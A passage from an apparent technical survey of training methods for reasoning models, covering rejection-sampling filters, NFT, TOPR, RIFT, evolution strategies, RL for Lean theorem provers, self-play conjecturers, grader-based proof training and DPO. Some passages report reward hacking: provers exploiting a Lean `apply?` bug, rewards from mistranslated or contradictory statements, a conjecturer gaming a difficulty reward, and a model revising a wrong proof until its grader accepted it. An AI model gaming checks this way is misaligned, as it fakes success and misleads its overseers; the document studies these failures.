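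Results elsewhere are mixed. When Wu and colleagues compared the method with DFT, it averaged 14.8% over five maths benchmarks on DeepSeekMath, compared with 9.8% for plain SFT. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 2.3%, below plain SFT's 3.2%.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) objects to giving every problem the same number of attempts, because a filter then keeps more solutions to the problems that the model already solves. The table shows how many of 64 attempts survive the filter at different pass rates. The last column sums the advantages that GRPO would give to those successes.

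| Pass rate | Solutions kept, each with weight 1 | Total weight of the successes under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | 0 |
| 90% | 57.6 | 19.2 |
| 50% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 2% | 1.3 | 9.0 |

Plain filtering gives a problem with a 90% pass rate 45 times as much weight as one with a 2% pass rate, while GRPO gives it about twice as much. The model learns least from the problems it always solves, but these fill more of the filtered dataset than any others. Of the problems with a 2% pass rate, 27% contribute nothing because all 64 attempts fail.

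Like supervised training on a model's own successes, the plain policy gradient favours easy problems. GRPO's normalised advantages largely remove this bias. Developers who filter solutions for supervised training can reduce it by capping the number of solutions kept per problem, or by making more attempts at the hard ones.

Even without such corrections, filtering does surprisingly well. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive with GRPO and PPO. In its ablations, GRPO's advantage came mainly from dropping problems on which every attempt failed, which filtering does automatically.

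### Using failures in a supervised loss

Discarding failures seems wasteful, especially on hard problems, where they are most of what the model produces. Running SFT in reverse uses them by lowering their probability, which works for a while but then ruins the model. Because $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, the model can keep reducing the loss by suppressing answers it has already stopped giving.

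On-policy RL is largely safe from this because an answer that has become rare no longer turns up in the batch, whereas in a fixed dataset it stays for the whole run. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) tested the naive version on school maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's output was degenerate.

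Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a neater way, which they call Negative-aware Fine-Tuning. Let $p$ be the old model's pass rate on a problem. Its answers are a mixture of successes and failures:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^{+}+(1-p)\,\pi^{-},$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^-$ that of its wrong ones. SFT on the successes trains the new model $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$. But since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is fixed and the attempts give an estimate of $p$, any guess at $\pi^+$ implies a guess at $\pi^-$:

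$$\pi^{-}_\theta=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}-p\,\pi_\theta}{1-p}.$$

The implicit negative policy, $\pi^-_\theta$, is defined by a formula that contains the model being trained, so it needs no second network. The method then trains by maximum likelihood on both halves of the data, fitting $\pi_\theta$ to the successes and $\pi^-_\theta$ to the failures.

Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, and one particular wrong answer makes up 30% of all its answers. That answer is then 40% of its failures. The formula implies a share of only 30% if the new model still gives that answer 30% of the time, but the correct 40% if the new model never gives it. Fitting the formula to the failures therefore forces the new model to stop producing them.

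With $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the loss for one attempt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}}=-\,r\log u-(1-r)\log\frac{1-p\,u}{1-p}.$$

The second term solves the problem with reversed SFT. It pushes down a failure's log-probability with strength $pu/(1-pu)$, which shrinks to zero along with $u$. At a pass rate of 25%, the strength is 0.33 at the start and 0.026 once the failure is ten times less likely.

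Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, training on the failures alone would lead to the same $\pi^+$ as training on the successes alone, so the failures would add no new information. They matter in practice because a real run has only perhaps 16 attempts per problem, and on a hard problem 14 or 15 of those may be failures.

#### When it is the same as GRPO

The method also gives each problem a weight. If this weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the model hasn't changed since it made the attempts, so that $u=1$, each success is weighted by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure by $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For one success in four attempts, these are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as the GRPO advantages. The two methods then have identical gradients, although this one is derived from maximum likelihood and GRPO from expected reward.

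NFT and GRPO updates are exactly equal only when each update uses a fresh batch of attempts. Chen and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, so only the first update in each batch matched exactly. After that, GRPO's clipping drops a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update, while NFT reduces the token's influence gradually. Chen and colleagues also weighted each problem by $1-p$, which corresponds to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

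Two Qwen models were trained on about 17,000 maths questions. Each round used 512 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The figures in the table are average accuracy over six maths benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Plain filtering | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| GRPO without the division | 49.8% | – |
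| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

NFT scores within a point of the best RL method on both models. Filtering alone achieves about 80% of NFT's improvement, though it falls further behind on the larger model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already memorise well enough, so learning from mistakes matters more for them. Filtering made the models' output less varied during training, while NFT and DAPO made it more varied.

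Training on failures accounts for only part of the gap between NFT and filtering. The NFT runs also gave extra weight to hard questions, which the filtering runs didn't, and Chen and colleagues found separately that such weighting improves results. The filtering in this comparison was also stronger than the early versions, because the model made new attempts after every 16 updates.

Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised learning lagged behind RL because it ignored negative feedback, and that RL is not inherently superior. That seems right, but a supervised loss whose first update is identical to GRPO's hardly replaces RL, because it needs the same verifier and the same fresh attempts.

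### Two simpler ways to limit the damage

Le Roux and colleagues get a similar effect by treating successes and failures differently. Their tapered off-policy version of REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm), called TOPR, applies the plain SFT update to successes. For failures, it reverses the update and multiplies it by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, capped at 1. This ratio is computed over the whole response, so it falls quickly as token probabilities drop. If the probability of each token in a 300-token failure drops by 1%, the update's weight falls to 5% of its original value.

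TOPR stayed stable on a fixed dataset where naive REINFORCE collapsed, and PPO stopped improving because its clipping soon excluded most of the data. Training on successes alone was also stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy. On the school maths problems, part of its gain came from formatting. The checker looked for the words "The answer is", and of the four methods compared, only TOPR greatly reduced the number of solutions without them.

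Le Roux and colleagues varied the effective share of successes in the training data from 1% to 100% and found that accuracy peaked at around 10–20%. They therefore adopted a sampling rule that favours failures, which the usual filter discards. From 64 attempts at each problem, they kept only the first correct one, and they filled the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen failures. On school maths problems the model reached 79.6%, against 75.4% with uniform sampling. The rule helped less early in training on MATH, when successes were still scarce.

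Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, change the loss for failures from a logarithm to a straight line. Successes have a reward of 1 and failures −0.2, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\big[r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term has a lower limit because a probability can't go below zero. The method needs no reference model, and its memory use peaked at about 20 GB, compared with 43 GB for DPO. It beat plain filtering in all six combinations of three small Qwen models and two sets of training problems, with eight attempts per problem. The gain was 2 to 4 points in five combinations and 11 in the sixth.

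The failures may not have produced these gains. The filtering runs used different training software and a learning rate five times as high. Also, unless the code applies the formula token by token, failures would have almost no effect when answers are long. The push against a failure is proportional to the total probability of the answer, which is about $10^{-14}$ for a 300-token solution whose tokens average a probability of 0.9. Changing the reward for failures from −0.2 to −0.8 moved average accuracy by less than a point, as expected if they mattered little.

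### Perturbing the weights

Evolution strategies keep the reward but don't compute a policy gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model at each step, added small random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then moved the original weights towards the noise from copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others. This needs no backpropagation, which saves a lot of memory. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best RL run, and a 7-billion-parameter one rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, against 55.1%. The smallest model rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while RL never got it above 0.5%, so searching over weights may sometimes improve a model when sampling answers doesn't. These results all come from one puzzle, though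 *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as competitive with RL in mathematical reasoning too. If every copy scores zero, the method still has no direction in which to move the weights. Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking than with RL, but the copies are still scored by the same reward, with any flaws it has.

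## Mathematical proof: exact checks that seldom pass, and proofs no program can check

A check that compares only final answers lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. A proof assistant avoids this by combining a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with a program that verifies every step. Lean, the proof assistant most AI researchers use, almost never accepts a wrong proof. But on hard problems it rejects nearly everything a weak model writes, and it can't check proofs written in ordinary language.

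### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and, after the word `by`, a proof:

```lean
theorem square_bound (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The first line states that $2ab\le a^2+b^2$ for all real numbers $a$ and $b$. Each line below it is a tactic, a command that builds part of the proof. The first tactic records that $(a-b)^2$ is never negative, using a lemma from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The second runs an automatic procedure for inequalities to derive the result from that fact. Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of logic.

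A reward of 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that fails is about as unbiased as a reward can be, because length, tone and formatting don't affect the kernel's check. The exceptions come from bugs in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in older versions of Lean, where a search command called `apply?` could report success for a proof that had never passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with RL, depended on this bug. Lean no longer has it, but RL reinforces a proof that exploits a bug as strongly as a real one, so developers also ban risky commands and check which axioms each proof uses.

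Checking also takes time, because Lean has to run every attempt and some tactics never finish. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) stop each check after 15 seconds. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) give no reward to any proof that contains the tactic `try`, because their model kept using it in ways that caused infinite loops.

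### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't establish that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The first line below is the correct conclusion, and the second swaps two quantifiers:

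```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The correct version means that some point $x$ is at least as high as every other point. The swapped version means only that for each point $y$ there is a point at least as high, which is trivially true because $y$ itself is such a point. A third version has the right conclusion but is false, because it omits the assumption that $K$ isn't empty, and an empty set has no highest point. A prover can therefore get an easy reward for proving the swapped version, but it can never get one for the third. In a pilot study, 19% of the statements that a leading automatic translator produced from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals.

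Lean's arithmetic causes further mistakes. In the natural numbers, Lean evaluates $2-3$ as 0, and division by zero also gives 0. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems stated in Lean, such subtleties account for 103 of its recorded misformalisations, or 35%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. A program could certify the fault for 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample. Many of the versions overlap, so these totals may count the same problem more than once. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements among the 488 competition problems of MiniF2F, the most common benchmark for provers.

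Training sets are probably worse, since models translate most of them with little human review. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 machine-translated problems, and only 3,323 remained after they removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of a translation error. Unprovable statements only waste attempts, but statements that are too easy can bias training. In one benchmark problem, a mistranslated condition contradicted itself, so any conclusion could be proved from it. A prover that trains on such problems earns rewards for finding the contradiction instead of doing the intended mathematics.

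### Expert iteration and its plateau

Provers have learned from their own verified proofs since the early days of language models. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a 774-million-parameter model that wrote proofs one tactic at a time. A search program tried several tactics at each point and continued from the most promising position. The model first learned from human proofs in Mathlib. Then, in each round, it searched for proofs of about 25,000 theorems, and the researchers retrained it on all the proofs it had found so far.

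Over eight rounds, the share of unfamiliar Mathlib theorems that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Using the same compute for more searches with an unchanged model proved fewer theorems. The model also learned to estimate how long the remaining proof would be, with positions it had visited but never proved serving as examples of dead ends.

Polu and colleagues noted that a Go program can play against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, whereas a prover faces a fixed list of statements. If a statement is too hard, nothing in the procedure generates an easier one to practise on. They therefore gave the model extra statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs, and it worked its way up from the easy ones.

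This works until suitable statements run out. The prover then finds more proofs of theorems it can already prove, while the remaining statements give it nothing to train on. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) report that expert iteration proved at best 13.1% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of machine-translated problems. Some of those statements are presumably false, so the maximum is below 100%, but the prover was still far from reaching it.

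### Inventing theorems to practise on

Dong and Ma's remedy, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), has the model write its own exercises. As conjecturer, the model proposes new statements, and as prover, it tries to prove them. The prover learns by ordinary expert iteration. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the current prover could barely prove, so its conjectures become harder as the prover improves. After generating 51.3 billion tokens, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 65.0% of MiniF2F's test problems, but only 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on an undergraduate competition much harder than most school contests.

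Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out when such a system keeps growing. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems if any prover of the type in question has nearly the same success rate on both. A prover that has mastered one theorem is then likely to manage its neighbours. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to neighbouring ones at random. In the simplest case, the network is well enough connected if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that every finite set $A$ of theorems satisfies

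$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\;\ge\;\deg(A),$$

where $|\partial A|$ is the number of links that lead out of the set and $\deg(A)$ adds up the number of links at each theorem in it. If this holds and the prover learns its training theorems well enough, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

A branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets the condition. Any connected group of $n$ theorems has $\deg(A)=3n$ and $n+2$ links leading out, so $\kappa=3$ is enough. A square grid fails the condition because a block of $k$ by $k$ theorems has $\deg(A)=4k^2$ but only $4k$ links leading out. As the block grows, a smaller share of its theorems border on anything new. The result doesn't establish whether real mathematics is more like the tree or the grid.

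Proving exponentially many theorems may also be of little use if they are all variations on a few sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few steps of one the prover already knows. A prover whose knowledge is spread out scores higher than one that knows the same number of closely related theorems. Chen and Li also describe a conjecturer that tries to maximise this spread.

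Bailey and colleagues saw this problem when they rewarded a conjecturer only for statements that the prover found hard but possible to prove. The conjecturer learned to write needlessly complicated statements, and late in the run, over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". Lean still checked each proof correctly, but the conjecturer's reward was biased because difficulty is a poor measure of how useful a statement is for practice.

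In their version, the conjecturer receives an unsolved target problem and writes a simpler, related one. Its reward is the product of two scores. The first is zero if the prover never solves the new problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, and otherwise rises with difficulty. A third copy of the model, the Guide, gives the second score by grading how relevant and how cleanly stated the problem is. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws, so the reward again depends partly on human judgement.

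The self-play system started from the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and ran for 200 rounds on the 3,323 problems. Within 80 rounds, it had solved more of them than the best method without self-play would ever solve, according to a curve fitted to that method's progress. By the end, it had solved more than the 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per problem. However, the small model had trained on these same problems, making millions of attempts. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve a particular list, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the model had become better at mathematics in general.

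### Learning from error messages

When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports where the proof failed and why. Suppose the model had used $a+b$ instead of $a-b$ in the example above. The first tactic would still pass, because $(a+b)^2$ is never negative either. The second would fail with the message "linarith failed to find a contradiction", because the recorded fact would no longer imply the result. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) found in *Compile to Compress* that this message made up 22.6% of the errors by a Kimina prover, an open model, on MiniF2F, and that three messages made up more than half. Because Lean sorts the many ways a proof can fail into a small number of types, a model that learns to repair one proof may be able to repair many others.

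The training data comes from problems on which the prover has both failed and succeeded. Each input is a failed proof with Lean's messages inserted at the relevant lines, and the target is an explanation, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by a correct proof. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the prover repeatedly tries to repair its own failed proofs until one passes, and the successful repairs become new training data. This second stage is needed because the prover starts to make different mistakes once it has learned to make repairs.

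The prover's input includes only its latest attempt and the messages about it, so the input stays short however many repairs the prover makes. Repair may also solve problems that more sampling doesn't. The original Kimina prover solved 10 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts per problem, and still only 10 with 256. The repair method achieved the best published PutnamBench results for provers of about 8 and 32 billion parameters at similar budgets. It uses failures that ordinary expert iteration discards, but failures on a problem can enter the first training set only after the prover has solved that problem.

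### What reinforcement learning adds

The best-known prover trained with RL is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It trained by trying to prove or disprove tens of millions of machine-translated statements, so it could learn even from false ones. On the hardest problems, it generated many variants of the target and trained on those, much as STP practises on its own conjectures. This takes enormous computing power. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a small, fully open prover with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. It proves 50.8% of MiniF2F's test problems within 16 attempts.

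RL doesn't always help a prover find new proofs. With a perfect checker, a user can generate hundreds of attempts and keep any that passes, so the chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate. If a model proves a theorem in half its attempts, improving this to 60% makes almost no difference to someone who makes 512 attempts. If it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, making each attempt 20% more likely to succeed raises the chance of finding a proof from 63% to 70%.

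He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems. It improved when it had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred it did worse than before training. GRPO had mostly reinforced correct proofs that the model already wrote often, and it almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. Their remedy reduces the reward for common proofs:

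$$r_i=R_i\Big(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\operatorname{rank}_i}{G}\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is Lean's verdict, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. The most probable attempt, if correct, earns 0.75, and a correct one at the bottom of the ranking earns almost 1. Wrong proofs still earn nothing. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved in a single pass, with 32 attempts at each.

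| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the new reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

Repeating the update helps because GRPO's clipping soon stops the common proofs from becoming any more likely, so the second update mainly raises the probability of the rare ones. The last two versions in the table also had a stronger KL penalty than plain GRPO, so the new reward and the second update may not account for all of the improvement.

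In experiments reported by He and colleagues, their version of GRPO clearly beat expert iteration. Bailey and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared three methods without self-play on their 3,323 problems. CISPO, a relative of GRPO, did worst because the model's proofs became too alike. Expert iteration came a close second to a method that trained only on correct proofs of problems the model solved at most half the time. Bailey and colleagues classify the winning method as RL, but its loss is the same log-likelihood as in supervised training on successes. The two results are compatible, since Bailey and colleagues trained for far longer and the change that He and colleagues made to GRPO is designed to prevent this loss of variety. In theorem proving, preserving the model's ability to produce rare proofs seems to matter more than whether the update is supervised or RL.

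#### Rewards for single steps

Lean can also make the reward less sparse, because it checks each tactic. In a failed proof, Kim and Yun give one score to the tactics before the first error and another to the faulty tactic and everything after it. They subtract the group's average pass rate from these scores and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic. These scores can produce an update even when every attempt in a group fails.

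With 64 attempts per problem, this raised STP's score on MiniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, and left its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, at about 19%. A second prover rose from 57.2% to 57.8% on MiniF2F and from 17.7% to 18.5% on ProofNet. These gains are measured against the provers before the extra RL, so some of them may come from longer training, although Kim and Yun also report that step scores beat whole-proof rewards in most settings. A valid step can also be useless. In the faulty proof with $a+b$, the first tactic would get the score for sound steps although it does not help complete the proof.

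Another way to give partial credit is to have a model grade failed proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill, which is picking the correct Lean proof from a pair where the other is flawed. Models had to choose correctly in both orders for each of 250 pairs, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8%, the best specialised prover 24.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.4%. A model that always picks the first proof would score zero, so scores below 25% suggest this kind of bias. Newer models would probably do better. But Lean can already separate correct proofs from flawed ones, and a grader for partial credit would have to rank two failed proofs, which this benchmark doesn't test.

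#### The strongest provers

The open provers that most of these studies build on combine supervised training with RL. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large general-purpose model broke theorems into smaller steps, and a small prover proved each step. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was fine-tuned on the assembled proofs, then trained with RL that rewarded proofs Lean accepted. Goedel-Prover-V2 trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and learned to use Lean's messages to correct proofs, then was also trained with RL. Its 8-billion-parameter version proves 90.2% of MiniF2F's test problems with 8,192 attempts at each, according to *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026).

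*Numina Fuse* (2026) reports that larger systems have since solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, with five such systems on the leaderboard by September 2026. One of them runs on DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model. Top systems usually plan a proof, test parts of it in Lean and revise it many times, so their scores don't isolate the effect of any training method.

### Proofs in ordinary language

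Most mathematicians write proofs in words, which no program can check. A model can grade these proofs, and its grades often agree well with those of human graders when it has a reference solution. But RL would require the model to grade every rollout, and some rollouts would still need to be good. A small model may never write a good proof for an olympiad problem.

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, use the grader to build a supervised dataset instead. Their method, SPLICE, involves three models. The demonstrator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, writes the solutions. The tutor, from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, has a human-written reference solution. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, later trains on the results. For each problem, the procedure goes like this:

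1. **Divide.** The tutor splits the reference solution into small steps.
2. **Attempt.** The demonstrator reasons about the problem and writes a solution.
3. **Check.** The tutor judges the written solution five times. If all five verdicts are positive, the reasoning and the solution enter the dataset.
4. **Cut.** Otherwise, the tutor finds the last paragraph of reasoning that made progress, and the program deletes everything after it.
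5. **Hint.** The tutor writes a hint towards the next missing step, in the demonstrator's own style, and the program adds it to the reasoning.
6. **Resume.** The demonstrator continues from the hint, and the procedure returns to the check.

Hints have five levels. The weakest only names the next goal, and the strongest carries out the step where the demonstrator is stuck. The level goes up when an attempt gets no more steps right than the best one so far, and down when it gets more right. Early on, the demonstrator often ignored hints, either ending its reasoning at once or starting the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and going back to its old approach. The program therefore blocks such words, and the token that ends the reasoning, for the first 200 tokens after a hint.

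SPLICE completed 2,130 of 2,500 problems. The demonstrator solved 768 of these unaided and needed at least one hint for the other 1,362. Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the same student on five versions of the data. For each version, the table shows the student's accuracy on three years of the AIME competition, its mean score on 45 olympiad proof problems, and how many of its 1,440 attempts at those problems scored at least 6 out of 7.

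| Training data | Examples | AIME | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Attempts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided solutions, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unaided solutions | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All completed SPLICE solutions | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, minus damaged ones | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| The same, minus those with excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

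In most of the damaged examples, the reasoning had grown too long and the tutor had shortened it badly. Removing them lowered the mean score slightly but produced many more nearly complete proofs. The improvement over unaided solutions is probably real, since the 95% interval for the gain in proof score runs from 0.09 to 0.27 points. But the gain is small, and a mean of 1.15 out of 7 is poor. About two thirds of the attempts scored below 1.

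The comparison with the 768 correct solutions is less convincing. The demonstrator had only one unaided try at each problem, and more tries would probably have produced more correct solutions. The tutor was also stronger than the demonstrator, so the student may have benefited from the tutor's knowledge as well as from the repairs. Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested how weak a tutor could be. They also didn't train a student with RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a grader for repaired solutions works better than using it for rewards.

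Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, put the grader inside the training loop. They first fine-tuned another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model that already writes good proofs. Training on 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, worked better than training on all 7,500 they had collected. They then trained the model further with GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate results and deductions for typical mistakes, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, marked every attempt from 0 to 7.

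Partial marks make the reward much less sparse than Lean's pass or fail. Qu and colleagues also removed problems that were easy for the model and those on which it had never scored. Only 2–3% of the remaining problems had no successful attempt out of 16. But each update required 1,024 gradings, whereas SPLICE uses its tutor only when building the dataset. The table gives scores on two sets of proof problems and one set with checkable answers.

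| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench, and RL produced nearly all of it on IMO-AnswerBench. These results don't compare the two methods directly, because RL started from the fine-tuned model and the table has no row for RL alone. Fine-tuning also caused the model to often ramble for hundreds of thousands of tokens, although no training example was longer than 45,000, and RL then shortened its answers.

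A grader that reads prose can be biased in ways that Lean can't. On a set of proofs with human marks, GPT-OSS-20B's scores, measured relative to each problem's average, differed from the human scores by 1.2 points on average. Mahdavi and colleagues cite a case in which a model kept revising a proof until both the model and its grader accepted a wrong solution. An experienced evaluator on the QED-Nano team read a sample of the model's proofs, found no clear sign of reward hacking, and mostly agreed with the automatic marks. Those marks came from Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests. The check would have been more informative with GPT-OSS-20B's marks, because GPT-OSS-20B was the grader used in training.

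## Training directly on preference pairs

Using a grader during training is expensive, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the grader from the training loop. Raters compare answers before training starts, and the policy then learns from these fixed comparisons by ordinary gradient descent.

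### How the reward model drops out

The ideal result of RLHF is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues read this formula backwards, to find the reward for which a given policy would be ideal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute, because both models can report the probability of a given answer. The second is hopeless, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

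$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with $s_\theta$, the "implicit reward", in place of the reward model's score.

In a hypothetical pair with $\beta=0.1$, training has made the preferred answer $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected answer $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ times as likely, a log-ratio of −1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The policy's predicted probability that a rater would pick the preferred answer is therefore $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$, and the loss is $-\log 0.57\approx0.55$, down from 0.69 before training.

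Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin and the same loss, but both answers would be less likely than at the start, and the lost probability would go to answers that nobody compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites experiments in which DPO made preferred answers less probable.

DPO reduces compute costs because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training, but it requires the same human comparisons, so the cost of raters doesn't change. Every pair gives an update, however hard the prompt, but someone must first produce two answers of different quality. If a model fails a maths problem on every attempt, its attempts include no correct answer to prefer.

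Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the labels easier to collect. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that KTO needs only binary feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, so a company can use ratings it already has. KTO computes the same log-ratio as DPO and compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. Training pushes approved answers above that point and disapproved ones below it. The drawback is that a single rating can reflect the user's reaction to the prompt's subject, which would cancel out if two answers to the same prompt were compared. For example, a user who dislikes the truth about their business plan may give a thumbs-down to any honest answer.

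### The same optimum, and so the same bias

Suppose the comparisons are unlimited and cover every pair of answers, and the policy can represent any distribution. The DPO loss is then lowest when the gap in implicit reward between any two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would learn the same gaps, and ideal RL against it would produce the same policy.

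In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, DPO at $\beta=0.25$ would therefore raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76%, as RLHF does. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues also applies to DPO because it describes the optimum, however training reaches it.

Preference pairs can't show which preferences are biases. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that the comparisons are equally consistent with a feature making answers better and with all the raters overvaluing it by the same amount.

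In one experiment, they added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names. DPO raised the share of answers the model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. With 227 real raters, DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in a small Qwen model and from 310 to 378 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though some of the extra length may have been useful. The same raters liked Markdown formatting about as much as length, yet DPO barely changed how often the models used it, so the strength of a bias in the labels doesn't by itself determine how much the policy will change.

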